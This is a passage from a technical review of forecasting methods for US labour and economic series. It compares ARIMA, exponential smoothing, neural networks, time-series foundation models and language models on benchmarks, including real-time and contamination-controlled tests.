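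The M4 competition, also in 2018, covered 100,000 series, 48,000 of them monthly. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network, which was close to 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three smoothing methods. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than that benchmark, and only one was more accurate than a persistence forecast with a seasonal correction.

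Smyl's hybrid gives each part the job it does well. Each series has its own smoothing coefficients, which track its level and seasonal pattern, while one LSTM learns from all the series together and adjusts the result:

forecast = level × seasonal factor × exp(network output)

Suppose shops in a region employ 400,000 people after seasonal adjustment and December's seasonal factor is 1.05. If the network outputs 0, the December forecast is 420,000, the same as exponential smoothing alone would give. An output of 0.01 raises it to about 424,000. The network doesn't have to learn the size of the series or its Christmas peak, and it can learn the rest from thousands of series.

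Networks trained on many pooled series did not always beat classical models on economic data, however. In 2021 Rakshitha Godahewa and colleagues published the Monash archive, a collection of forecasting datasets with scores for standard models. One dataset holds 107 monthly series from FRED-MD, which the models forecast twelve months ahead. The MASE was 0.47 for exponential smoothing and 0.53 for ARIMA, against 0.64 for DeepAR and 1.82 for a Transformer. DeepAR's error was about 20% higher than ARIMA's, even though it learned from all 107 series. The comparison used only one twelve-month forecast per series, and the networks ran with largely default settings, so a tuned DeepAR might have done better.

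### fev-bench

Foundation models changed which methods generally forecast best. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models on 100 forecasting tasks, most of them with forecasts from several dates. The table converts the models' scores into average errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better.

| Model | Type | Relative MASE | Relative quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
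| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 0.645 | 0.527 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 0.698 | 0.578 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 0.700 | 0.574 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Trained on each task | 0.795 | 0.678 |
| DeepAR | Trained on each task | 0.825 | 0.709 |
| Average of statistical methods | Local | 0.836 | 0.793 |
| AutoARIMA | Local, linear | 0.884 | 0.787 |
| Persistence | Baseline | 1.167 | 1.454 |

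Chronos-2's error on the first measure is 27% lower than AutoARIMA's. DeepAR beats AutoARIMA by 7% and the Temporal Fusion Transformer beats it by 10%. AutoARIMA's score slightly understates its accuracy, because the model exceeded a six-hour limit on four tasks and received the seasonal naive score for them.

Most of the tasks are far from economics. Energy, retail and cloud computing supply 66 of the 96 datasets, and many have hourly or daily readings with strong cycles. Persistence forecasts such data badly, but it is hard to beat on the unemployment rate. Shchur and colleagues recalculated the quantile loss scores with each frequency weighted equally, which gives monthly, quarterly and yearly data more influence. The foundation models stayed well ahead, but after this change the average of statistical methods beat other models more often than the Temporal Fusion Transformer did.

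In one task close to labour forecasting, models forecast employment, inflation and the federal funds rate from FRED-MD twelve months ahead, starting from 20 dates and using four other indicators as extra inputs. If the test windows are consecutive and don't overlap, they cover twenty years, including the 2008 recession and the pandemic. The paper publishes only averages over many tasks, so its tables don't show which model forecast employment best. The data come from a single August 2025 snapshot, so the models received revised figures for every earlier date.

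Using indicators that change over time cut Chronos-2's error by about 10% on the 42 tasks that had them. Forecasting several target series jointly cut the error by only about 1% on the 35 tasks that had more than one. The gain from indicators may not transfer to labour data, because many of the benchmark's indicators have known future values, such as a shop's planned promotions, whereas an economist doesn't know next year's interest rate.

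### Benchmark contamination

Leakage through pretraining also affects the general benchmarks. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Marcel Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, and an overlap of just 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

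In fev-bench, developers have to declare which datasets their model trained on. Shchur and colleagues then replace the model's scores on tasks that use those datasets with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model with no declared overlap. Moirai 2.0 had overlap on 28% of the tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on 10% and Chronos-2 on none. When Shchur and colleagues dropped the ten tasks that affected any model other than Moirai, the ranking didn't change.

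The check depends on honest and complete declarations, and the rule doesn't cover training on the same data at another frequency. A network trained on quarterly US employment could be scored on the monthly employment task without penalty, even though its training data covered the 2008 recession and recovery. Training on related series causes a similar problem, since manufacturing payrolls and total payrolls collapsed in the same month of 2020.

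The foundation models' lead could be real despite contamination, since Chronos-2's lead over AutoARIMA is large and holds on tasks with no reported overlap. But the lead on old economic data is an upper estimate of what a forecaster would get on new data. Researchers can avoid contamination by testing on newly generated series or on real outcomes from after the training data end. Live benchmarks such as Meyer's TS-Arena collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, but researchers have to wait months for results on monthly data.

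### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

Ebrahim and colleagues used both approaches to test TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million weights, and its developers report it ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks.

The main test used 7,200 series generated from nine equations. ARIMA or exponential smoothing can represent five of the equations exactly, and a sixth is an ARIMA process with changing volatility. The other three produce a series with a sudden jump in its level, growth that flattens out, and demand that is zero in most months. Each series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, which made 36 combinations of equation and length. Every method forecast twelve steps ahead. AutoARIMA and AutoETS, which chooses among forms of exponential smoothing, selected their own specifications. Their input included whether the data were seasonal, while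 TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

The table divides each method's MASE by that of the best method in the same combination.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the shortest seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
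| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was never more than 31% worse than the best method, while every classical method was at least 2.2 times as bad as the best method in at least one case. But TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA were almost equal in a typical case. TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 of the 36 combinations and AutoARIMA in 9, with no detectable difference in the other 16.

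AutoARIMA did worst on seasonal series with 24 observations. Two years of monthly data include each calendar month only twice, and the program fitted no seasonal term to any of these series. Repeating last year's values was more than twice as accurate. With four or more years of data from the same equation, AutoARIMA recovered the seasonal pattern, and its error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. For labour data that have not been seasonally adjusted, a foundation model or last year's figure is therefore safer when a new regional series has only two years of history, while seasonal ARIMA is better for a long series.

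Most labour forecasters use long, seasonally adjusted series. Of the nine equations, an ARIMA(1,1,1) with a steady upward drift is the closest match to such series. Its MASE values are high because errors build up over twelve steps, while MASE divides them by the size of a typical one-step change.

| Observations | Persistence | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.41 | 5.28 | 4.66 |
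| 48 | 4.25 | 4.68 | 4.27 |
| 96 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 4.02 |
| 200 | 4.51 | 4.20 | 4.30 |

With 24 or 48 observations, persistence beat both AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3, even though an ARIMA equation had generated the data. On short series from the three simplest ARIMA equations, having to choose which terms to include raised AutoARIMA's error by 10% to 14% compared with an ARIMA model given the right terms. Once it had 96 observations, AutoARIMA was slightly ahead of TimesFM-3, and the US unemployment series has more than 900.

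TimesFM-3 avoided large failures, but four other foundation models did not, with worst ratios from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. When Ebrahim and colleagues made the classical methods test for seasonality themselves, AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. The ratio fell because the benchmark, the seasonal naive forecast, got worse without the seasonality specified in advance, not because AutoARIMA improved.

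The advantage also disappeared at longer horizons. At 25 to 48 steps, AutoARIMA had the smaller worst case across all the equations except flattening growth, 1.41 against 1.80. On flattening growth with 200 observations, the series had already settled near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. A budget office that forecasts employment three or four years ahead should therefore compare its forecasts with the latest level.

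Although simulated data can't leak, they can resemble training data. Google trained TimesFM-3 partly on synthetic series, some of which probably came from similar equations, and Ebrahim and colleagues couldn't measure how much this helped the model. They fixed the main design and five hypotheses before producing any forecasts, and added the worst-case ratios afterwards. None of the hypotheses held without qualification. For example, AutoARIMA was the hardest method for TimesFM-3 to beat, though they had expected it to be an average of classical methods.

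### TimesFM-3 on the M4 series

Ebrahim and colleagues sampled 1,000 real monthly series from M4, some of which TimesFM-3 may have seen in pretraining. Each series had at least 120 training observations, and they forecast 18 months ahead from up to three dates. TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.914, against 0.923 for AutoARIMA and 0.907 for the average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA. TimesFM-3 did not differ significantly from either (p = 0.27 for both).

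They then shortened the histories and kept the same test months. The table gives the mean MASE.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
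| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

With 24 months of data, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than AutoARIMA's. With the full history, a median of 281 months, the gap shrank to 1%. This fits the argument that data from other series help most when a series is short, though Ebrahim and colleagues did not test the 24-month gap for significance. The US job openings series, with 311 figures, is long enough for the advantage to be small, but the three years of data on demand for individual skills are not.

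On the same 1,000 series, four entries from the 2018 M4 competition beat every foundation model on the official M4 score, which averages the sMAPE and the MASE relative to a seasonally corrected persistence forecast (lower is better). Smyl's hybrid scored 0.848, TiRex 0.855, TimesFM-3 0.862 and AutoARIMA 0.891. The comparison favours the 2018 entries in one respect, since their developers built them for the M4 series and the foundation models ran without any adjustment.

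### US economic series from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant test for labour forecasting evaluates models on outcomes later than their documented training data. Ebrahim and colleagues took the 101 FRED-MD series with complete data from January 1990 to June 2026. Each model received the 240 months up to December 2024 and forecast the next 18. MASE here is the average error divided by the average change over twelve months, so a value of 0.54 means the average error was about half a typical year's movement.

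| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Mean MASE, November 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.722 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.746 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.756 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.808 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.857 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.608 | 0.404 | 0.833 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 | 1.145 |

AutoARIMA's mean error was 11% lower than TimesFM-3's, but the difference was not significant. The median errors were close, and TimesFM-2.5's was slightly lower than AutoARIMA's. TimesFM-3 fell behind on a few series where it extended a recent movement much too far. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates well past the point where they slowed. In the same forecasts at eleven to eighteen months ahead (last column), AutoARIMA's lead over TimesFM-3 widened to 16%.

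TiRex, the best of the foundation models here, is a descendant of the LSTM and has about 35 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as TimesFM-3. It had the lowest quantile loss of all the methods, 0.229 against AutoARIMA's 0.241, so its forecast ranges were more useful even though its central forecasts were slightly less accurate than AutoARIMA's. AutoARIMA's 80% intervals were too wide and contained the outcome 91% of the time.

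The design removes most, but not all, of the risk that a model had memorised the answers. Google released TimesFM-3 two months after the last test month, so the claim that it had not seen the test data depends on Google's description of the training data. The 101 forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they start from the same month in the same economy and the same surprises affect them all. Another test from a different date could change the ranking. The test has no persistence forecast, and its seasonal naive benchmark is weak for series that grow because it repeats figures from a year earlier.

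The data are the August 2026 vintage, in which the payroll figures for late 2024 already include most of the 2025 benchmark cut that the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish until 2026. Every model had this advantage, so the ranking may be sound even if the forecast errors are too small. Using the monthly vintages on the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page would avoid this problem, and Carriero and colleagues used them to test MACROCAST.

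### Whether the unemployment rate was included

The 101 series almost certainly did not include the unemployment rate. Ebrahim and colleagues do not list the series, but they required a value for every month, and the rate has a permanent gap in October 2025. It could have qualified only if someone had filled the gap with an estimate.

The same rule would exclude every other FRED-MD series from the household survey, including the labour force and the duration of unemployment. It would also exclude consumer prices, because the October 2025 consumer price index is missing, the first gap since 1921 (O'Trakoun, *Phantom Figures*, 2025). These two groups account for most of the 25 series that the study left out. Payroll employment should have qualified, because it has an October figure. FRED-MD has no series from the job openings survey.

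The test therefore provides some evidence that AutoARIMA forecasts payrolls at least as well as foundation models do, but none about unemployment, job openings or consumer price inflation.

### Inflation and GDP

Anna Almosova and Niek Andresen (2023) forecast monthly US consumer price inflation with an LSTM that used only past inflation. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than a simple autoregression but only as good as a seasonal ARIMA. As with youth unemployment, much of the network's apparent lead depended on whether the linear model had seasonal terms.

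Adding other data improved forecasts more than adding a neural network. Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues (2021) gave several methods a large set of economic indicators and found that a random forest forecast US inflation best. Its squared error was up to 30% lower than that of the standard benchmarks, or about 16% lower in RMSE terms. Random forests also did well on unemployment in Lopes Muniz's tests.

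The evidence for GDP is weaker. Few of the tests in which Moirai or pooled recurrent networks did best used only outcomes from after the training period.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, built BISTRO by taking a foundation model pretrained on general time series and training it further on the bank's large collection of macroeconomic data. BISTRO can also make conditional forecasts, for example of inflation if oil prices follow a given path. The further training could reduce the kind of error TimesFM-3 made with interest rates. However, because the model has learned from most of the world's macroeconomic history, very little is left for testing it fairly.

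### The case for combining forecasts

Since the ranking changes with the length of the series, the horizon and the test period, a forecaster can rarely know in advance which model will do best. Averaging several forecasts reduces the cost of a wrong choice. If two unbiased forecasts have typical errors a and b, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

√(a² + b² + 2ρab) / 2

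Suppose a network's RMSE is 10% higher than ARIMA's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of the two forecasts has an RMSE 6% lower than ARIMA's. The average beats ARIMA at any correlation below about 0.81. At 0.9 it is 2% worse than ARIMA but 7% better than the network, so the forecaster loses little by averaging the models instead of choosing one. A weaker model is therefore worth including if it makes different errors. A network and an ARIMA model that both follow the last observed value closely may make errors too similar for averaging to help.

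Combining forecasts has worked well in competitions. Twelve of the seventeen most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The runner-up, FFORMA, used machine learning to weight simple methods according to features of each series, such as trend and seasonality. FFORMA came first in Ebrahim and colleagues' sample of 1,000 series, ahead of Smyl's hybrid.

An equal-weighted average of forecasts is vulnerable to a member that fails badly. Its absolute error can't exceed the mean of its members' absolute errors, but it can easily exceed the best member's. In the simulations, Theta did very poorly on one kind of seasonal data, which made the average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA less accurate overall than AutoARIMA alone. On the 101 economic series, the average came within 3% of AutoARIMA and beat both Theta and AutoETS.

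The obvious next combination is a foundation model with an ARIMA model, since they have different weaknesses. TimesFM-3 does better on very short series, and AutoARIMA does better on long seasonal series and at distant horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues averaged only classical methods, so their results don't show whether the mixture would beat AutoARIMA on economic data. Testing it would take little computing time, since TimesFM-3 needed about 0.05 seconds per series on an ordinary processor and AutoARIMA needed 2.4 seconds. TimesFM-3's licence rules out commercial and production use without a separate agreement, so a forecasting office would more likely use Chronos-2 or TimesFM-2.5, whose weights are under an open licence.

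## Real-time tests on US payrolls and the unemployment rate

AutoARIMA had the lowest average error on 101 US economic series from 2025 and 2026, but all the models in that test received revised figures, and the series almost certainly did not include the unemployment rate. An actual forecaster has only the figures published by the time of the forecast. The most thorough attempt to test models under that condition was made with MACROCAST, a small neural network built for US economic data. It was much more accurate than a very simple equation on payrolls but barely more accurate on the unemployment rate.

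### How revised data flatter a model

In a hypothetical payroll series, the true monthly gain varies around its average with a standard deviation of 100,000 jobs, and 80% of any deviation carries over into the next month. The first published estimate typically misses the true gain by 60,000 jobs.

Using only revised data, a researcher estimates the coefficient at 0.8, applies it to the previous month's accurate figure and gets an RMSE of 60,000. A forecaster using the same equation in real time must apply it to the first estimate, and gets an RMSE of 77,000. Always forecasting the average gives an RMSE of 100,000 in both cases. Relative to the average, the equation therefore reduces the RMSE by 40% in the researcher's test but by only 23% in practice.

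The forecaster could also fit the equation to first estimates. The coefficient then falls to 0.59, because the latest figure is less reliable, and the error falls to 73,000. So both the training data and the forecasting data have to come from vintages. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation, credits Clements and Hendry (2005) with the principle that a test is in real time only if the researcher rebuilds both the sample and the model at every forecast date. Most studies use the newest data throughout, a practice known as "pseudo-real-time".

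Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, points out that using data vintages keeps later revisions out of the data a researcher feeds into a model, but not out of what a pretrained network has already learned. Ahmed proposes a version of the foundation model Chronos-2 that forecasts both the first published value and the value 180 days later, but has run the method only on simulated data, without Chronos-2.

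Retraining a large foundation model on older data costs too much for most researchers, so it is hard to measure how much hindsight improves its forecasts. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) instead gave hindsight to the linear models, in forecasts of 120 FRED-MD series from 1985 to 2019. A Bayesian VAR and a factor model estimated only on data up to each forecast date were about as accurate as the best foundation models. When estimated on all the data up to December 2022, both beat a one-lag autoregression, or AR(1), on most series and were clearly better than the foundation models.

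TimesFM's forecasts of housing starts may show the same effect, because its training data included the 2007 housing slump. A year ahead, it predicted the slump almost perfectly and had about half the AR(1)'s error.

### How MACROCAST avoids later data

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to be small enough to retrain every month. It has about one million weights, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. It is a recurrent network whose memory H, a table of numbers, changes each month according to

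H(t) = A(x(t)) H(t−1) + B(x(t)) x(t)

where x(t) is the month's data, and A and B are tables of weights that depend on x(t). As with an LSTM's gates, a month with a large shock can change how much of the past the network keeps. But the new memory is a linear function of the old one, so a computer can process the whole series in parallel, while an LSTM has to go through it month by month.

In the first of two training stages, the network learns only from simulated data, about ten million series with trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and other patterns. This stage takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor and happens only once.

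For each monthly vintage of FRED-MD, the second stage starts again from that network and retunes it. Carriero and colleagues estimate Bayesian VARs, a factor model and two-lag autoregressions on the vintage, then simulate 1,200 datasets from them, each with 400 months of all 126 series. They make another 900 datasets by joining randomly chosen two- to eight-year stretches of the vintage. These stretches can include real recessions, so the network is not limited to the mostly linear dynamics of the simulating models. Retuning takes nine minutes, and the whole monthly update takes less than 45 minutes.

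This removes almost all hindsight, with two minor exceptions. The rules for transforming each series come from a 2016 paper that used the full sample, and the people who designed the simulated series knew about the recessions of 2008 and 2020.

### The test and its results

The test covers 123 series and about 300 monthly forecast dates from August 1999 to December 2024. At each date, every model received that month's vintage of the data, in which the latest payroll and unemployment figures are for the month before. A forecast "zero months ahead" is for the current month, and a forecast "one month ahead" is for the next month. Carriero and colleagues scored the forecasts against the vintage published about six months after the target month and excluded forecasts for January to June 2020.

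The table gives each model's RMSFE divided by that of an AR(1). The errors are for the change in a single month, in percent for payrolls and in percentage points for unemployment.

| Months ahead | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payrolls** | | | | | |
| 0 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.807 | 0.747 |
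| 3 | 0.925 | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.851 |
| 6 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.896 | 0.849 |
| 9 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.951 | 0.859 |
| 12 | 1.042 | 1.022 | 0.963 | 1.009 | 0.900 |
| **Unemployment rate** | | | | | |
| 0 | 0.834 | 1.011 | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.029 | 0.980 |
| 6 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 1.007 | 1.052 | 0.992 |
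| 9 | 1.035 | 1.013 | 1.026 | 1.079 | 1.001 |
| 12 | 1.046 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.036 | 1.001 |

MACROCAST forecast payrolls most accurately at every horizon from one month onwards. Its lead over the AR(1) was significant at the 5% level up to nine months ahead and at the 10% level at twelve months. The other models' gains over the AR(1) were significant only at zero or one month ahead. MACROCAST's error one month ahead was 13% below the Bayesian VAR's, but Carriero and colleagues tested each model only against the AR(1), so they don't show whether this gap is statistically significant.

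In one-month-ahead forecasts of the unemployment rate, the Bayesian VAR, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 had errors about 18% to 19% lower than the AR(1)'s. MACROCAST's error was 18% higher than the Bayesian VAR's. At horizons of six months or more, no model's error was more than 1% lower than the AR(1)'s.

MACROCAST did unusually well on payrolls compared with other series. Across all 123 series, its median ratio was 0.971 one month ahead and 0.995 twelve months ahead. For the typical labour-market series one month ahead, its ratio of 0.958 was worse than the factor model's 0.945 and Moirai 2.0's 0.929. Its lead on payrolls and unemployment was widest in the 2008 recession, and on unemployment it fell behind the AR(1) between 2022 and 2024.

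### How good a benchmark is the AR(1)?

The test includes no ARIMA model with a moving-average term, though such a term should help forecast payroll growth. The AR(1) uses only the latest monthly change, and a large part of that change is sampling error. A moving-average term would base the forecast on an average of several months, which is a better estimate of the underlying pace of hiring.

Suppose the underlying pace of job growth has a standard deviation of 100,000 jobs, each month keeps 95% of the previous month's deviation from the mean, and sampling error adds noise with a standard deviation of 75,000, about the Bureau's standard error. The best AR(1) then has a coefficient of 0.61. An ARIMA(1,0,1), which has one more coefficient, does better on the same data. The table compares its gain over the AR(1) with MACROCAST's gain in the real test, with months ahead counted the same way for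 both.

| Months ahead | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,0,1), invented data, ratio to AR(1) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| MACROCAST, actual payrolls, ratio to AR(1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

From three months on, one extra coefficient could account for nearly all of MACROCAST's lead. The 25% gain one month ahead is much larger than any gain in the example, so the network probably learned something more about the near future. But the real payroll series may not behave like the invented one, and only a comparison with an ARIMA model estimated on the same vintages could settle the question.

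The pandemic may have weakened the benchmark further. Carriero and colleagues excluded the first half of 2020 from the scores, but they don't mention excluding it from the data used to estimate the AR(1). Payrolls fell by about 20 million in April 2020 and rose by more than 2 million in May, a reversal large enough to dominate the least-squares estimate. By a rough calculation from the official figures, the AR(1) coefficient was about 0.6 before the pandemic and about 0.1 afterwards. With a coefficient of 0.1, the AR(1) nearly always forecasts a gain close to the long-run average of around 200,000 jobs, but in 2021 employers were adding about 600,000 a month.

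On the same rough figures, July to December 2020, which is included in the scores, could account for more than a third of the AR(1)'s total squared error on payrolls. The 25% gain may therefore depend heavily on one unusual half-year, when any model that followed recent months would have scored well.

For the unemployment rate, a linear benchmark may be less accurate than persistence. In the ten-model test in *4Cast Lab*, cross-validation on earlier data selected linear models at all four horizons, and these were 9% to 35% less accurate than persistence. The MACROCAST test has no persistence forecast, so it doesn't show whether the AR(1) was also less accurate.

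Leakage can't explain MACROCAST's lead on payrolls. Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 may have seen some of the test data in pretraining, and the training data of the first Moirai included much of FRED-MD. Any such leakage would have favored those models over MACROCAST, which still had the lowest payroll error at five of the six horizons. Leakage isn't needed to explain the unemployment results either, since the Bayesian VAR did as well as Chronos-2 one month ahead using only the vintages.

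### Why payrolls and unemployment might differ

Carriero and colleagues don't test why MACROCAST did so much better on payrolls, so the explanations below are conjectures.

One possible explanation is that payroll growth is easier to forecast than changes in the unemployment rate. The pace of hiring lasts for months or years, while the monthly change in the unemployment rate is mostly sampling noise. This would explain why every model fails beyond three months, but not why three other models beat MACROCAST by a wide margin one month ahead.

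Those three models must have used a predictive signal in recent data. The Bayesian VAR can get it from other series, such as new claims for unemployment benefits. MACROCAST may have learned to ignore it, because most of its simulated datasets come from two-lag autoregressions and tightly shrunk models, where small movements in unemployment carry little information about the next month. A network trained on such data would forecast almost no change, so its ratio would be close to 1.

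A model with weak results on monthly changes can still produce a useful forecast of the level. Suppose unemployment rises by an average of 0.05 points a month for a year, with random monthly movements of 0.15 points around that trend. A model that correctly forecasts this trend has an RMSE only 5% below that of persistence on each monthly change. But persistence misses the average rise every month, and these misses add up, so the model's error on the level at the end of the year is 35% lower. Budget offices need forecasts of the level, which the MACROCAST test doesn't score.

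### Foundation models against linear ones on revised data

The 2024 study by Carriero and colleagues, which they updated in August 2026, evaluates forecasts of the level of the unemployment rate. It uses revised data, so it probably overstates the accuracy of every model, and that of the foundation models most. "One month ahead" means the first month after the latest figure. The table gives errors for 1985 to 2019 relative to those of an AR(1). The simple network is a feedforward network with one hidden layer and twelve past values as inputs.

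| Unemployment rate, level | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Factor model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Simple network | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Moirai (large) | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| TimesFM | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The factor model was at least as accurate as the best foundation model at every horizon. Its 15% gain at twelve months was significant at the 5% level. The simple network had no meaningful gain at any horizon.

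On payroll growth, the foundation models did slightly better than the linear ones one month ahead, at 0.82 for TimesFM and 0.83 for Moirai against 0.87 for the factor model. At three months, TimesFM and the factor model tied at 0.75. At six and twelve months, all these models were within 1% of the AR(1). In the MACROCAST test, which runs to 2024, the Bayesian VAR beat the AR(1) by 7% at six months. The difference between the two tests would be consistent with the pandemic having worsened the AR(1)'s forecasts, but the tests also differ in period and data.

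The study also comes closest to testing DeepAR on labour data. Carriero and colleagues trained it on all the series together and found it no more accurate overall than the simple network. They report this in a footnote, without separate results for employment or unemployment.

Foundation models sometimes made very large errors. On one series, the error of Lag-Llama, an early foundation model, was more than seven times the AR(1)'s one month ahead, while the Bayesian VAR's was never more than 16% above the AR(1)'s. Newer versions are less prone to such errors. Moirai's worst one-month-ahead error fell from 1.44 times the AR(1)'s in its first generation to 1.07 times in its second, and Chronos-2 had a lower median error than the Bayesian VAR and the factor model at every horizon. Chronos-2's lead may partly reflect its training data.

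Retraining the foundation models on FRED-MD helped very little. Combining them with a linear model worked better. Carriero and colleagues first forecast with a Bayesian VAR, then used a foundation model to forecast the VAR's remaining errors, and added the two forecasts. With Moirai as the foundation model, the combination's median ratio one month ahead was 0.973, compared with 0.983 for the VAR alone and 0.999 for Moirai alone. The combination's worst ratio was 1.14, compared with 1.44 for Moirai alone.

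They attribute the gain to TimesFM and the VAR forecasting mostly different series well one month ahead, when the correlation between the two models' performance across series was 0.07. At six months the correlation was 0.59, and the combination helped less. However, the gain from averaging forecasts of a single series, such as unemployment, depends on how closely the models' errors on that series move together from month to month, which this correlation doesn't measure.

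### Comparisons with professional forecasters

The MACROCAST test doesn't include human forecasters, but two other recent studies compare models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, the survey did poorly on pre-pandemic unemployment at short horizons. A pretrained transformer called TPFN did best four quarters ahead. It improved on an autoregression by an average of 48%, compared with 25% for the combination of decision trees and linear terms, 20% for a random forest and 18% for neural networks trained on the study's data. Average gains can hide a few very bad quarters, and after an adjustment for these, the random forest nearly matched TPFN and the neural networks fell far behind.

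*LGB+* (2026), a study of the tree-based combination, also compares the models with the survey. It concludes that the survey has an advantage when a policy shift changes how the economy behaves, because participants can use their own judgement and real-time information.

### Language models that remember the figures

Language models such as ChatGPT can also produce economic forecasts, and their training data include most press coverage of the unemployment rate. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that language models can recall some recent economic statistics precisely but are less accurate for earlier periods. The models sometimes blended first published figures with later revisions or with figures for neighbouring periods. They also tended to treat data as available before the release date. A language model asked to forecast as of a past month may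 therefore use figures that had not yet been published.

Telling a language model to ignore later information doesn't reliably stop it from using that information. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models recalled exact economic and financial values from before the end of their training data, even when told to respect an earlier cut-off. They argue that such a test can't distinguish skill from memory, since both can produce the same right answer. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compared forecasts for real dates with forecasts under a false date. All the models it tested forecast higher GDP growth for the real date, and none reliably followed an instruction not to use later information.

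Hiding the date doesn't work well either. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave a 2026 language model undated snapshots from 147 months. The model named the exact month in 81% of queries and came within a month of the right date for 99% of the months.

A model that recognises the month doesn't necessarily rely on memory to forecast. In that study, the model's errors in recalling past values did not show up in its forecasts. Its advantage over persistence on large movements was bigger in months it couldn't recall (1.63 points) than in months it could (0.17 points). Most studies don't include this check.

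In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation as if from past dates, and it was about as accurate as existing benchmarks. But its forecasts of inflation that had not yet happened were largely inaccurate and out of date.

A live test removes the problem, because the model makes its forecast before the official figure exists. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, ran such a test for six months with four 2025 language models that could search the web. Every hour, each model estimated the next release of 16 US indicators, including payrolls and the unemployment rate. They compared these estimates with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, the Federal Reserve banks' estimates and the forecasts of an automatic ARIMA model.

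The best language model, GPT-5, tied with the Bloomberg economists on the study's overall score. The score compares the movement in share prices predicted from each model's forecast with the actual movement when the figure comes out, rather than measuring forecast errors directly, so indicators that move the stock market count for more. In a second test, which simulated bets on a prediction market, several of the models were competitive with the Chicago Fed's estimate of the unemployment rate.

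The models could have looked up the economists' forecasts online, but Zhao and colleagues ran three checks and found no sign of copying. For each figure, the models start forecasting only in the last week of the month it describes and continue until its release weeks or months later, depending on the indicator. Much of the relevant news is already out when they start, and six months include only about six payroll reports. The test provides no evidence about forecasts several months ahead, where the models in the MACROCAST test had so much trouble predicting unemployment.

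## Recessions, the pandemic and other breaks

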